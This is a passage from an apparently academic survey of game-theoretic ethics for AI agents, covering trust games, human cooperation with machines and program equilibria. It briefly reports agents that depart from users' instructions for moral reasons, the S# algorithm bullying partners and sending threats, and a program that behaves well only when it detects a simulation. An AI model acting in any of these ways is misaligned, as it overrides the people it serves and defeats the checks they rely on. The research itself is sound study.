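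Many people, including many philosophers, think player 1 should not divert this train, because she would be killing player 3 rather than only allowing player 2 to die. A designer could lower player 1's payoff for diverting the train, but would then have to make this distinction by hand in every new game.

### Marking one action as passive

Conitzer and colleagues propose marking one action at every decision point as passive. In this game, the passive action is leaving the train alone. They don't say how a solution rule should use the mark, and the obvious ways give very different results.

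The mildest rule uses the distinction between active and passive choices only to break ties. Player 1 then lets the train run, but she would divert it if player 3's death counted as −0.99 instead of −1. A stronger rule subtracts a penalty *k* from the value of any active choice that leaves someone else worse off than the passive choice would. Suppose she values everyone's payoffs equally and there are five people on the first track. Letting the train run is worth −5 and diverting it is worth −1 − *k*, so she diverts it if *k* is below 4. An outright ban works like an infinite penalty, so she would let any number of people die to avoid killing one.

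These rules take little extra computation in a perfect-information game. For each option, backward induction only has to compare each player's payoff with what that player would get from the passive option. With *m* players, the work grows in proportion to *n* × *m*.

However, the mark does not help with trust in the small trust game, because it makes omissions easier to excuse and the betrayal there is an omission. Player 2 can keep the $300 by doing nothing, so keeping it is the passive action and neither the penalty nor the ban applies. The game still ends at (100, 0).

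A game tree also does not record some moral differences between active choices. Conitzer and colleagues mention that most people think it wrong to kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Diverting a train from five people to one has the same payoffs and the same passive action, doing nothing, yet many people who condemn the surgeon would divert the train. Conitzer and colleagues also list intentions, rights and roles as morally relevant, and expect that the tree may need further extensions.

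*Counterfactual harm* (2022) offers a more general way to use a passive action. In its definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off had the agent followed a default action or policy. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) objects that, under this definition, an agent who takes the default action never harms anyone, even a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and accidentally injures a patient. The second paper instead compares the outcome with a default level of welfare, which need not result from any particular action. This suits the trust game better. If player 1's default is the $100 she started with, player 2 leaves her below it by keeping everything. The trust procedure also uses $100 as its first target, but it calculates that number, whereas the designer has to supply the default level of welfare.

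### What counts as doing nothing

People respond to the difference between acting and leaving things alone. In *Status quo effects in fairness games* (Cox, Servátka and Vadovič, 2016), 416 students in New Zealand played one of two games with identical payoffs at the leaves. In one, player 1 starts with $15 and player 2 with $5, and player 1 can give player 2 $5. In the other, both start with $10, and player 1 can take $5 from player 2. Either way, player 1's choice leads to (15, 5) or (10, 10). Player 2 can then pay $2 to cut player 1's money by $6 if the split is unequal, or pay $1 to give player 1 $2 more if it is equal.

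| Player 2's response | Player 1 acted | Player 1 left things alone |
|---|---|---|
| punishes her at (15, 5) | 40% (she took $5) | 24.3% (she gave nothing) |
| rewards her at (10, 10) | 37.5% (she gave $5) | 13.3% (she took nothing) |

Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts no difference between the columns, because it uses only the money at the leaves. Cox and colleagues find strong evidence against that prediction when they pool their three experiments, but only the first shows a clear overall difference by itself.

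They explain the results with an axiom from an earlier theory that a generous or selfish act changes the other player's goodwill more if it overturns the status quo than if it upholds it. A solution rule could use the passive mark similarly, to make player 2 owe more for an active gift than for restraint. This would support trust, unlike the ban on active harm, because player 1 has to act to give her money away.

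It is hard to decide what to mark as the status quo. In these games, it depended only on the starting balance and whether the wording was "give" or "take". Conitzer and colleagues point out that people can judge the same dilemma differently depending on its wording or on which dilemmas they saw before it. An AI system meant to predict human judgments has to reproduce such framing effects, while one meant to judge coherently may have to avoid them.

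*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) tested language models on pairs of dilemmas in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. In one pair, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend will do so only if the agent says to, and in the second, the friend will do so unless the agent objects. An agent that cares only about what happens to the deer should act in exactly one of the two versions. Across 218 such pairs, the rate at which the eight models chose inaction in both versions ranged from 6.3 percent (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 55 percent (Gemma 3 12B). These cases were unusually hard, and the average rate was about 30 percent, compared with about 12 percent in a random sample of the dilemmas that the researchers had filtered out.

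*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models preferred inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than a representative sample of Americans did. It also found that most of the models tended to answer "no", so rephrasing the question could change their decision even when the physical action was the same.

Both teams call the preference for inaction a bias. But someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die could have a reason to refuse to act in both versions of a dilemma. An agent that strictly obeyed the passive mark would score as heavily biased on this test. Manipulation is the more practical worry. If an agent builds its game trees from verbal descriptions, whoever writes the description can influence which option the agent treats as passive.

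### Desert from outside the game

What a player deserves may depend on events before the game began as well as on her earlier moves. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a player with a criminal conviction, and propose extending the tree to record such facts.

Cox and colleagues varied one source of desert by giving students their starting money at random in some sessions and having them earn it by solving math problems in others. Among those in the role of player 1 who received $15 at random, 63.6 percent gave $5 away. This fell to 34.3 percent among those who earned the money in a tournament and about 28 percent among those who earned it by reaching a fixed target. Player 1 also took money less often when both players had earned theirs. Player 2's responses showed no such effect, so people may respect earned money when they divide it and still repay favors and slights as usual.

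The simplest extension would list an entitlement for each player next to the tree. The trust procedure could use these entitlements as its first target in place of the selfish solution. In the robbery game, where player 1 can leave player 2 alone for (2, 2) or threaten him for (3, 1), suppose each player is entitled to 2. Only (2, 2) meets that target, so player 1 must leave player 2 alone, and the procedure stops there instead of allowing the robbery. But someone has to decide the entitlements. The experiment based them on a math test, which few people would accept as a way to decide who deserves a kidney.

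### Letting verdicts and human judgments correct each other

Machine learning could find some of the missing facts. Conitzer and colleagues suggest collecting human judgments on many dilemmas, describing each dilemma by abstract features, and training a classifier to predict which actions people consider wrong. One of the features could be the output of a game-theoretic procedure. If the classifier learned to disregard that output in certain cases, the designer would know where the procedure needs improvement. For example, people would presumably reject the enormous sacrifices that the trust procedure sometimes requires for a trivial benefit.

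Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, tested a similar idea, though without game trees. They used 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should hit. Their theory assigns a value to each of two groups of pedestrians:

value of a group = weights of its members + weights of the principles that apply to it

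The more valuable group is more likely to be saved. One principle lowers a group's value if the car would have to swerve to save it. The weight on this principle, estimated from data, is in effect a penalty for departing from the passive action. The theory predicted 75.6 percent of decisions correctly, compared with 76.8 percent for a neural network.

The researchers then looked for dilemmas where the theory disagreed most with the network, rather than with the raw answers, which can be badly misleading. In one dilemma, 99.4 percent of 649 participants apparently chose to run over four people instead of a dog and three cats, while in 44 similar dilemmas no more than 25.5 percent did. In the largest disagreements, the theory sometimes favored saving an animal because the human was crossing illegally and the car would have had to swerve, so the researchers added a principle that favors humans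 over animals. After four rounds of corrections, the theory matched the network's accuracy and was still easy to interpret.

The researchers also gave the first set of new principles to the network as inputs, which improved its predictions on small datasets but not on large ones. Verdicts from game theory might therefore be most useful to a classifier when human judgments are scarce.

Matching human judgments more closely does not always make a theory more ethical. Agrawal and colleagues had to add an exception for criminals, because people were less willing to favor them over animals. In a follow-up experiment, participants chose to save a criminal over a dog 11 to 28 percent less often than they chose other people. A designer who corrected every mismatch between the theory and human judgments would build this attitude into the agent.

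### Defining a dilemma in logic

An agent could also check whether it faces a dilemma before deciding what to do. Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, define this formally for one player or a group of players. A player faces a dilemma between several statements if

1. each of her available actions guarantees that at least one particular statement will be true, whatever the others do
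2. no smaller selection of the statements has this property.

Suppose an agent has two actions, one that kills Alice and one that kills Bob. She faces a dilemma between "Alice is dead" and "Bob is dead". Now add a third action that leaves it to chance which of them dies. This action guarantees neither statement, so she no longer faces a dilemma. Naumov and Yew prove that a standard definition of blame can't be used to distinguish the two situations. On that definition, an agent is to blame for something if she could have prevented it, and in both situations she could have prevented either death but not both.

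The definition is easy to check in a small game. The second condition holds exactly when, for each statement, some action guarantees that statement and none of the others. An algorithm can therefore list which statements each action guarantees by reading every cell of the game's table once per statement. Groups are harder to check, since ten cars with three options each have 59,049 joint actions.

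Naumov and Yew also give each action a cost and each player a limit on the cost she will accept. If a car's four options would kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, each option's cost is the number of deaths above the unavoidable minimum of 5, so the costs are 0, 4, 0 and 2. With a limit of zero, only the first and third options remain. An infinite cost represents an absolute prohibition. In the runaway train example, player 1 faces a dilemma between the two deaths, but if diverting the train has infinite cost and her limit is finite, only one action remains and she has no dilemma. The logic can express a ban on killing, but it doesn't determine which action the ban covers.

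An algorithm could use such a check to decide when to stop and ask a person. The list of statements would need to be chosen carefully, because by this definition anyone who can choose between tea and coffee faces a dilemma between "I drink tea" and "I drink coffee". An agent could also escape the dilemma about Alice and Bob by committing to a coin toss, even though one of them would still die. The definition also does not help the agent choose an action.

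### Planning under several moral theories

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a way to choose actions even when moral theories disagree. Its model resembles a Markov game with one player and a fixed number of steps. In place of the usual reward, the model has a set of moral theories, a ranking of those theories, and the considerations they depend on, such as utilities or duties. The ranking is lexicographic, so a theory matters only when the theories ranked above it don't settle the choice. Two theories may share a rank.

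The agent chooses by hypothetical retrospection, a method from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) had already applied the method to single actions. The agent imagines each way a plan could turn out and looks back on its decision from that outcome. A theory attacks an outcome if it supports an objection such as "you should have chosen the other plan, which broke no moral principle". A plan's non-acceptability measures its exposure to such attacks, and the agent prefers the plan with the lowest non-acceptability.

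The test case, called the Lost Insulin, is about whether to take another person's insulin for someone who needs it. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the role of the ranking. Suppose taking the insulin is certain to save the patient, while waiting for help carries a 30 percent risk of death. A utilitarian theory objects if the patient dies, and a duty-based theory objects to any theft:

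| Plan | Chance of a utilitarian objection | Chance of a duty-based objection |
|---|---|---|
| take the insulin | 0% | 100% |
| wait for help | 30% | 0% |

If the theories share a rank, the agent waits, because a 30 percent chance of an objection is better than a certain objection. If the utilitarian theory ranks first, the agent takes the insulin, and would do so even if the risk of death were one in a million, because the lower-ranked theory's objection has no effect on the choice. A designer who finds both results too extreme would need something between equal rank and strict priority.

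To limit how many plans it has to compare, the search discards dominated plans, which are no better than some other plan in any respect and worse in at least one. The number of remaining plans can still grow exponentially with the number of decisions. With two undominated options at each of 30 independent decisions, there would be more than a billion plans.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compares five types of agent, including a utilitarian one, a duty-based one and one that combines both approaches. The agents can depart from a user's instructions for moral reasons and revise their plans as they go. They behaved very differently in a small simulated search-and-rescue task, so the choice of moral theory has practical consequences. But a designer would have to write new revision rules for each domain.

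The 2025 planner treats everything outside the agent as chance with known probabilities, so it can't yet solve a game. To choose a gift in the small trust game, player 1 would need to know the probability of each of player 2's replies. The designer could take these probabilities from experiments, but a different partner might reply differently, especially one who was also weighing several moral theories.

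A version for games would therefore need theories and a ranking for every player, and a solution in which each player's plan is the least objectionable given the others' plans. Such a solution may not exist if the players do not randomize. For example, if choosing the same action is objectionable under player 1's theory and choosing different actions is objectionable under player 2's, one of them always has a reason to switch. Randomizing solves this problem in ordinary games, but the proof relies on expected payoffs, and non-acceptability is not an expected payoff because it depends on which other plans were available.

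The planner would also have to decide which player an objection is aimed at when several choices led to the outcome. In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, Shi (2023) studies two kinds of responsibility for players who move in turn, one for failing to prevent an outcome and one for bringing it about. In some situations neither kind applies to anyone. Shi shows that this gap disappears if players can also be responsible at a higher level, roughly for who ends up responsible.

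## Using these procedures with people

Most of these procedures return a plan for every player, but an agent that plays with a person controls only its own part. Using the person's part to predict what they will do is often a mistake, because even a good account of how people should play can fail to predict how they actually play.

In the small trust game, the trust procedure has player 1 give $100 and player 2 return $200 of the $300. An agent that followed this procedure as player 2 would be decent and even generous, but the procedure predicts people's behavior poorly, since real second movers returned 37 percent of the money on average, not 67 percent. Backward induction predicts the behavior of the many people who return nothing, but few of us would want an agent that always keeps the money.

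An agent can first replace each of the person's decisions with a chance move, using probabilities based on evidence about people. It then makes its own decisions by its ethical rule. The trust procedure ranks only definite outcomes, so it also needs a way to compare gambles. The simplest way is to compare average amounts of money.

### When trust pays

Suppose the agent is player 1, and let *q* be the probability that the person repays, which means returning $200 after a gift of $100 or $100 after a gift of $50. Otherwise he returns nothing. On average the agent ends up with

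give $100: *q* × 200 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = 200*q*

give $50: *q* × 150 + (1 − *q*) × 50 = 50 + 100*q*

give $0: 100

All three options are worth $100 when *q* is one-half. Giving everything is best when *q* is higher, and keeping everything is best when it is lower. Giving $50 is always worth the average of the other two options, so it never beats both.

Giving half can still be the right choice for an owner who dislikes risk. Suppose *q* is 0.6 and the owner values a sum of money at its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last. Keeping all the money is then worth 10, giving it all about 8.5, and giving half about 10.2.

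Concern for the other player lowers the threshold. If the agent adds a tenth of the person's money to its own, giving everything is worth 180*q* + 30, which is more than 100 when *q* exceeds 0.39. The threshold falls because the money triples even if the person returns nothing, and the agent puts some value on what the person gains.

### How people repay machines

The easiest figures for *q* to find come from games between people, and they can be far too high when one player is a machine. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with participants from an online labor market, who knew whether they were playing with a person or a machine. The machine cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

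In their trust game, player 1 can stop at (30, 30) or let player 2 choose between (70, 70) and (0, 100). A point was worth two cents, and 403 people took part in the first experiment. About 200 people played each of three other games in which both players choose at the same time, and 326 played a new game called Reciprocity. These are the shares who cooperated:

| Game and role | With a person | With a machine |
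|---|---|---|
| Trust, first mover | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second mover | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, last move | 43% | 22% |

The differences for first movers and in the Stag Hunt are small enough to be chance. The other four are statistically significant.

Karpus and colleagues found that people cooperated less with machines because they were more willing to take advantage of a cooperative machine than of a cooperative human. The researchers had expected that mistrust might be the reason, but among second movers in the trust game, 83 percent expected a machine partner to cooperate and 79 percent expected a human partner to. People also weren't just trying to outscore the machine. In the Stag Hunt, a player who deserts a cooperative partner finishes ahead of that partner but gets 50 points instead of 100,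 and there people treated machines much as they treated each other.

Isoni and Sugden pointed out that a first mover who trusts may only be hoping for a profit. The Reciprocity game addresses this problem. Player 1 opens the game, and player 2 can then take a risk for player 1's benefit with no chance of gaining anything herself. Player 1 then chooses between two stars each and taking all four. Taking this risk is therefore clearly kind of player 2, yet only 11 of 51 people shared with a machine that had taken it, compared with 21 of 49 who shared with a person. Those who took everything also felt less guilty when the partner was a machine.

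An agent moving first in their trust game should expect more points from trusting when 70*q* is more than 30, which means *q* must exceed about 43 percent. At the repayment rate for machines, trusting yields an average of about 24 points, less than the safe 30. A human first mover could expect more than 52. However, the rate for machines is based on only 77 second movers, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 45 percent.

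### The same game in Japan

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 earlier participants in the United States (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). Japanese second movers repaid machines 56 percent of the time and people 66 percent of the time. At 56 percent, trusting a person earns a machine about 39 points on average, so the same selfish agent should trust people in Japan but not in the United States.

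On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited a machine rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. The difference in guilt might explain the difference in behavior, but the evidence is only a correlation.

The paper's abstract describes the exploitation of machines as absent in Japan, which is too strong. Across both games combined, Japanese participants cooperated with 61 percent of machines and 69 percent of people. A study this size had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a real gap that small. The evidence better supports the claim that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, although this difference was clear only in the trust game and not in the prisoner's dilemma.

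These rates also may not carry over to the small trust game. Repaying takes 30 of player 2's 100 points in the experiments, but $200 of his $300 in the small trust game, so 56 percent may well be too high there. The data are also from 2021 or earlier, before most people had talked to a chatbot.

### Estimating *q* for one partner

An agent that meets the same person repeatedly can begin with the average and correct it. A standard way is to treat the average as a number of imaginary past encounters:

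estimate of *q* = (imaginary repayments + real repayments) ÷ (imaginary encounters + real encounters)

Suppose the agent starts with ten imaginary encounters and a repayment rate of 34 percent, or 3.4 repayments. After three real repayments in a row, the estimate is 6.4 ÷ 13, or 49 percent. After a fourth, it is 7.4 ÷ 14, or 53 percent, and giving everything becomes worthwhile. The number ten is a judgment about how much people differ. If they differ a lot, a smaller number is better, because a person's own record is then better evidence about him than the average is.

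However, an agent that gives a person nothing never sees whether he would have repaid. It has to learn this from his dealings with others or accept some early losses to find out. Small gifts limit these losses, but a person may repay small gifts so that he can later receive a large one and not repay it.

A designer without data might use a language model in place of people. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) builds a chain of a model's answers, each depending on the previous one, that settles into the model's expectations of a partner in the trust game before it has any evidence. It then explores using the model with the most human-like expectations to replace a large group of participants.

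*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard could imitate how people open a one-shot trust game, but repaid trust very differently from people in repeated games. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect imitation of people playing with people would give an American *q* of 75 percent instead of the 34 percent the agent needs.

### When the agent is the one trusted

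None of this matters when the agent is player 2, because the person has already handed over her $100 and has no choices left for the agent to predict. The trust procedure's rule for what the agent owes her does not use *q*.

An agent has reason to repay a person who trusted it, even if many people would not have repaid the agent, because *q* describes people in general and not those who trusted it. In the American trust game, 78 percent of first movers trusted the machine. An agent that kept their money because second movers tend to exploit machines would punish one group for what another group did.

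Karpus and colleagues warn that machines that learn from their dealings with people may come to expect less cooperation and so cooperate less themselves. This caution is reasonable when the agent moves first. A designer can keep it from affecting whether the agent repays others by using the estimate of *q* only in decisions where the agent has something to risk.

Repeated dealings complicate this. If the person kept the agent's money yesterday and trusts the agent today, the agent might reasonably deduct what she owes. The deduction still depends on what she did, not on a forecast.

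### An algorithm that gets people to cooperate

In repeated games, an agent can influence what people do as well as predict it. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared 25 algorithms across many repeated two-player games and found that S++ did best overall. Before play starts, S++ computes several compromises between the players. One is close to the most equal outcome, and two others give one player as much as possible while the other still gets what she could guarantee herself. For each compromise, S++ prepares two strategies, one that only follows the compromise and one that also punishes a partner who deviates from it until he has gained nothing by deviating.

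S++ then chooses among these and a few other strategies by means of an aspiration level, the average payoff it currently treats as achievable. It considers only strategies that could reach this level, follows one for *m* rounds, and then updates:

new aspiration = λᵐ × old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) × average payoff in those rounds

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. If λᵐ is 0.9, the aspiration is 3 and the last rounds brought only 1 on average, the new aspiration is 2.8. An algorithm that keeps meeting defectors thus gradually settles for less.

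Crandall and colleagues count a round as cooperative if the players reach the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome with the highest product of the players' gains. They measure each player's gain from what that player could guarantee alone. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Each can guarantee 1, so mutual cooperation has a product of 2 × 2 = 4. Taking turns as the lone defector gives each player 2.5 on average, for a product of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

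In four games of at least 50 rounds each, S++ and its human partners cooperated in fewer than 30 percent of rounds, though pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently. The researchers then let players send each other messages from a fixed list before each round. Their extended algorithm, S#, tells its partner what it plans to do under its current strategy and favors strategies that fit its partner's proposals. In the final study, with 66 participants and three games, exchanging messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Participants were not shown whether their partner was a person or S#, and many could not tell.

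People caused part of the remaining trouble. Many stopped cooperating after cooperation was working, which nearly always left them worse off, and a good number broke their promises, while S# seldom did either.

S# is designed to increase its own payoff and uses fair compromises as one means to that end, so it is not an ethical procedure in the sense of the earlier sections. The underlying S++ tends to start by trying to bully its partner, and it exploits weaker algorithms when it can. S# also sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and its messages during a punishment express pleasure at the partner's losses. The study is good evidence that a machine can get people to cooperate, but a designer who wants an agent to treat fairness as a goal in itself would have to remove some of S#'s behavior, which might reduce cooperation.

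### What has been tested with people

The experiments with S# come closest to testing these procedures among those described here, because S# computes a nearly equal outcome and the researchers measured success by the product of gains. No machine in these experiments followed the trust procedure, limited trust, perfect prediction or a computed contract with a human partner. The machine in the trust games of Karpus and colleagues only copied how often people cooperate.

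Recent work with language models does not fill this gap. Much of it uses the models in place of people instead of having the two play together. *When Trust Collides* (2025) does put people and machines together in a prisoner's dilemma with different kinds of opponents, followed by a questionnaire and an interview. All 30 participants had used language models before, and 23 used them almost every day. They are a small and unusual group from which to estimate how the public would behave, and their opponents did not follow any of these ethical procedures.

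A proper test could use the online platform described in *The Morality Game* (Stanley, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where people and programmed players play game trees together for real money. Researchers can set how much a programmed player values others' payoffs and how envious it is, so altruistic and inequality-averse agents would need little extra work. Participants also predict their partner's choice on each of the partner's turns. Testing the trust procedure would require a new kind of programmed player. Researchers could then compare how much people give this player with how much they give a selfish or an altruistic one.

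### Payoffs that the agent gets wrong

In an experiment, the researcher sets the payoffs and everyone can see them. Outside experiments, an agent has to guess how much a person values each outcome. Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, stresses that any model of a situation leaves out nearly everything, which is a problem only when it leaves out something important. An agent whose measure of success ignores trust and the welfare of society will deliberately exploit partners who have made themselves vulnerable. Those partners then trust less in later interactions, so the damage spreads beyond the one game.

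An agent with a better measure of success can still misjudge how good an outcome is for the person. The trust procedure tolerates some mistakes because it uses only each player's ranking of the outcomes. It produces the same plan whether or not the agent knows that $100 buys a week's food for player 1. An altruistic agent that counted her dollars at the usual value would help her too little.

But a small mistake can change the order. Suppose player 1 can give only all or nothing, and the agent overlooks that giving takes time she values at $10. The agent returns $100, which it calculates will leave her exactly as well off as if she had kept her money. She actually ends up with the equivalent of $90, so the agent has betrayed her by its own rule. With the right payoffs, returning $100 would not meet the target and the agent would return $200, so the $10 mistake leaves her $100 worse off.

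The agent could guard against this by repaying enough to cover the largest hidden cost it thinks likely. In this example, it would return $200 whenever it suspected any cost, which is expensive for its owner. It could also ask her about the cost, but she would have a reason to exaggerate.

Another approach is to learn payoffs from people's behavior. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* reviews this research. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's principle that a machine should start out uncertain about what people want and treat their behavior as the main evidence. The review adds that behavior is an imperfect guide to what people want, because moral, social and financial pressures constrain what they do.

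Inferring people's preferences from their behavior creates a problem for the trust procedure. Suppose a person returns $200 out of $300 because he thinks he owes it. An agent that infers his wishes from this will conclude that he prefers (200, 100) to (0, 300), and will set the payoffs accordingly. The first round of backward induction then ends at (200, 100), and the procedure treats this result as what the players can expect without any trust. His sense of duty is now part of the baseline from which the procedure calculates his duties. To avoid counting it twice, the designer would have to separate what people want from what they feel bound to do, and behavior alone rarely shows the difference.

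### People with a different idea of fairness

A person may mean to be fair and still not do what the agent's procedure prescribes. Many people would say player 2 has done his duty if he returns the $100 that player 1 risked, but the trust procedure prescribes $200 when the $50 option is present. An agent that treated every shortfall as a betrayal would hold a grudge against someone who thinks he behaved well.

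The break-even calculation also changes. Let *r* be the probability that he returns $100 after a gift of $100, and *s* the probability that he returns nothing. Giving everything is now worth 200*q* + 100*r*. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, this is more than 100 exactly when

*q* > *s*

Trust therefore pays if people are more likely to repay in full than to return nothing, however many return just what they received. For example, if 30 percent repay in full (*q*), 50 percent return just what they received (*r*) and 20 percent return nothing (*s*), giving everything is worth $110 on average, even though fewer than a third of people do what the procedure asks.

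*Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* studies a game, the Block Dilemma, in which such differences can prevent cooperation. The players share a set of blocks. One fair solution is efficient but risky, others are safer but waste part of the gain, and still others are efficient but favor one player. Two players who both want fairness can therefore disagree on which kind. According to the paper, S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it cannot talk to them.

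Talking helps because the partner can name the outcome he has in mind. An agent that uses one of the ethical procedures could likewise propose its own solution first, then accept any other that leaves both players better off than they would be without trust. In the small trust game, acceptable outcomes would include (100, 200) if the agent is player 1 and is content to break even. Kuipers points out that ethical knowledge differs between societies and one person belongs to several at once, so no single setting will suit everyone the agent meets.

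### Telling people how the agent decides

A designer has to decide whether to tell people that their partner is a machine, and whether to tell them what rule it follows.

Telling people that they are playing with a machine can make them cooperate less. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a person or with S++. The researchers misinformed about half of them about which it was. People cooperated 46 percent of the time with S++ and 41 percent with each other. But when they were told that S++ was a machine, cooperation fell by about ten percentage points, which eliminated its advantage. The researchers told another 190 people that they would do better to treat the machine as if it were human, but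 this made no difference.

They leave open whether machines should therefore be allowed to hide what they are. An agent can't ask each person for permission, because asking would reveal that it is a machine, so people would have to agree on a general policy beforehand. Karpus and colleagues add that people who are unsure whether they are dealing with a machine might start to treat other humans worse. It may be less troubling to tell people who gains from the machine's success. The 2025 comparison of countries cites research in which people shared more with a computer when they knew that its winnings went to another person. In the American trust game, though, people kept exploiting a machine that earned money for an institution.

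Whether the agent should reveal its rule depends on its role. If the agent is player 2 and player 1 knows it will return $200 out of $300, she doubles her money by trusting it, and the agent gets $100 instead of nothing. But if the agent is player 1 and always gives everything, revealing this only tells player 2 that he can safely keep the money. Karpus and colleagues warn that publicizing that machines are benevolent could encourage people to exploit them in this way. An agent can fairly safely announce that it repays trust and that it trusts people who have repaid it before.

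The announcement has to be accurate and short enough to understand. A designer might summarize the trust procedure as "You will not lose by trusting me." In the small trust game, this promises player 1 only her $100 back, which gives her no selfish reason to take part, even though the agent would return $200. It would be better to state how much the agent will return.

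## Using these procedures with other artificial agents

An agent that always plays ethically is easy to exploit. As player 1 in the small trust game, it loses $100 to every partner who keeps the money. The owner of a selfish program can make this worse by running thousands of copies and sending them all to the same generous agent. The break-even calculation from the previous section would limit the losses, but an agent that follows it also turns away honest partners when most partners are dishonest. Unlike people, however, programs can read each other's code before making a move.

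### Programs that read each other

Suppose each owner submits a program, and each program receives the text of both programs before it chooses. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs for which neither owner can gain by submitting a different one alone. Howard introduced the idea in 1988 and Tennenholtz developed it in 2004, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge recount in *Program equilibrium* (2011). Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise defects. A designer can build the same test around the trust procedure:

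1. Compare the text of the other program with the text of this one.
2. If the texts are identical, run the trust procedure and follow its plan.
3. If they differ, run backward induction and follow its plan.

In the small trust game, if both players use this program, player 1 gets $200 and player 2 gets $100. If player 2's owner submits a program that keeps the money, the texts differ, so player 1 gives nothing and player 2 gets $0 instead of $100. If player 1's owner submits a different program, player 2 keeps whatever he receives, so player 1 gets at most $100 instead of $200.

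In every two-player game with perfect information, an owner cannot gain by switching from the program to another one. If the owner switches, the partner plays its part of the selfish solution. That solution is an equilibrium, so the owner can get at most the selfish payoff. The trust procedure, at least in its reconstructed form, never gives a player less than that.

Other ethical solutions can fail this test. In the game where player 1 can stop at (2, 0) or let player 2 choose between (0, 5) and (3, −1), perfect prediction leads to (3, −1). If step 2 used perfect prediction, player 2's owner would submit something else and get 0 instead of −1. In the robbery game, the Rawlsian rule leads to (2, 2), but player 1's owner can get 3 by switching, because player 2 hands over the money under backward induction.

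A harsher fallback can support such outcomes. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* credits Tennenholtz with a theorem that any payoffs the players can reach by randomizing independently can arise in a program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what she could guarantee herself. In the robbery game, player 2's program can fight whenever the other program isn't a copy. Player 1 then gets 0 by threatening him and 2 by leaving him alone, so (2, 2) is stable. Subgame perfection excluded this threat because player 2 would not carry it out, but a program that he can no longer change will. However, both players get 0 if player 1's owner submits a robber anyway.

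The theorem also covers outcomes that few people would call fair. In the small trust game, every division from (100, 200) to (300, 0) is the outcome of some program equilibrium. Programs can protect an agreement by reading each other's code, but their owners still need some other way to choose one.

Step 3 also has a defect. Suppose a person, or an honest program from another designer, gives $100 to the program above. The texts differ, so the program keeps all $300. Player 2 doesn't need this protection, since he moves last and already holds the money. It would be better if only player 1 fell back on backward induction, and player 2 followed the trust procedure's plan with everyone. In this game, player 1's owner still couldn't gain by switching, because her best result against such a partner is the $200 she gets by giving everything.

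### When the programs are not copies

The trust procedure compares the programs' texts, so even an extra space makes two programs count as different. Two companies could both adopt the procedure, write it in different programming languages, and end up at (100, 0). Comparing the programs' behavior instead is not a general solution, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave alike. Istrate's version of Kantian equilibrium for programs had the same problem of defining when two programs are the same. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) calls the exact-copy equilibrium fragile and unlikely to occur in practice.

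A program can run the other program to see what it does, but if both programs begin by running each other, neither finishes. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations stops with probability ε at each level. The last program in the chain cooperates and every program above it copies that choice, so both cooperate. The two programs can have different code and different values of ε.

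The drawback is computing time. With ε = 0.01, a chain contains 100 runs on average. A smaller ε makes the chain longer but reduces what a defector can gain. In Rabin's prisoner's dilemma, a program that always defects gets 6 with probability ε = 0.01 and 1 otherwise, or 1.05 on average, far below the 4 it would get by cooperating. Oesterheld's program averages 0.99 against this defector, compared with 1 if it always defected too. In the model of *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, payoffs shrink as programs take longer, so a long chain would reduce them.

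The small trust game is easier, because player 1 only has to run player 2's program once, on a gift of $100. If that program repays without first examining player 1's code, no chain arises. But a program that uses chance may repay in one run and not in the next, and a program that can tell a simulation from the real game can repay in the simulation and keep the money in the real game.

A program can instead search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate, and cooperate only if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other rather than waiting for each other forever, which follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove that a statement is true if the system can prove it, then the system can prove the statement. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it exists, both programs find the proof and cooperate,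 so the statement is true. The system can derive this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Each program then finds that proof and cooperates.

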